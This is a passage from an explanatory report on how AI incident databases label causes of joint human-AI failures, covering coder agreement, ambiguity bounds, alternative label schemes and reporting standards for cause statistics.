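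Baumann and colleagues, by contrast, found that models were no more reliable on tasks where people agreed more. The two results are compatible because Baumann's team compared whole tasks after removing the disputed texts, while Nakamura and colleagues compared disputed and undisputed texts within each task.

Better instructions can help coders agree. When Nakamura and colleagues clarified the rules for one of the studies, agreement between the three people rose from about 0.27 to 0.64 on Krippendorff's alpha. The people who run a database could likewise instruct coders to choose Human whenever a driver was supposed to be supervising. Agreement on San Antonio would improve, but only because the rule had fixed the answer in advance.

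Nakamura and colleagues propose bounds for the ambiguity that remains. An analyst counts all the ambiguous cases one way, then the other, and publishes both totals. In the invented example, the Human share would be 25–35%. If joint failures made up 40% of a collection, the range would be 40 points wide and nearly useless, but reporting a single figure would hide the same uncertainty.

Another suggestion is to use disagreement between models to find ambiguous cases, and to have people check a random subset of cases. The human check is essential because models that share a bias would agree on whom to blame for a joint failure, making it look like a clear case.

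### Alternatives to one label

A database can also change what it records. The scores and votes below are invented.

| What the database records | San Antonio | Cost in comparability |
|---|---|---|
| Every cause that contributed | Human and AI | Percentages can add up to more than 100, and do not match those from single-label databases |
| A relevance score for each cause | Human 0.8, AI 0.7 | The same score can mean different things from different models |
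| Each coder's answer | Two for Human, one for AI | Results depend on how many coders there are and who they are |
| A fourth value, Both | Both | Human and AI totals fall when the value is introduced, unless someone relabels the old incidents |
| No answer when the case is unclear | Unclear | Percentages cover only the answered cases, and classifiers may abstain at different rates |

The MIT AI Risk Initiative has suggested relevance scores but warns that language models tend to bunch their ratings in a narrow part of a scale. If one model scores most causes between 0.6 and 0.8 and its replacement uses the full range, the same cut-off will produce different totals for the two models.

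In and colleagues kept each answer from three experts who judged failures of AI agents. All three experts faulted only 16.2% of the steps on the combined list, while 56.1% were faulted by just one. The work took about 346 hours for 289 logs. Several models could replace some of the experts. The models should preferably come from different companies, since In and colleagues found that different models disagreed more than repeated runs of the same one. But an even split among coders may mean either that both causes were plainly present or that the report was too vague to show either.

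Abstaining makes more sense when a report is vague than when a joint failure is as well documented as the San Antonio crash. If a classifier abstained on every crash like that one, the statistics would cover only the simpler incidents.

A "both" label is easy to read and keeps the percentages adding up to 100, but classifiers may seldom use it, as happened with shared fault in Michigan. Before publishing a total, a database's maintainers would need to check many incidents with that label and many without it.

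The best option is probably to ask separately whether a person's lapse contributed and whether an AI system's limit or error did, allowing "can't tell" for each. Researchers can then measure error rates and correct the totals for each question. They can also compare the results with older statistics by counting incidents with one yes as Human or AI and using bounds for incidents with two. This approach needs a larger human-checked sample, because a classifier that answers each question well on its own may still miss many of the incidents where both answers are yes.

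### What a published cause statistic should state

Whichever record a database keeps, readers need the following to judge a total:

- **Question:** what the coder had to decide, such as the main cause or every contributing cause, and which incidents the total covers.
- **Scheme:** the taxonomy and its version, including the rule for joint failures.
- **Model:** the exact version and prompt, any others that the researchers tried, and whether the same ones labelled every year.
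- **Agreement:** a separate figure for each label, both between people and between people and the model.
- **Error rates:** sensitivity and specificity for each label, the number of incidents people checked, how they chose them, and the interval around the corrected total.
- **Ambiguous cases:** their share of all incidents, and the totals with all of them counted first one way and then the other.
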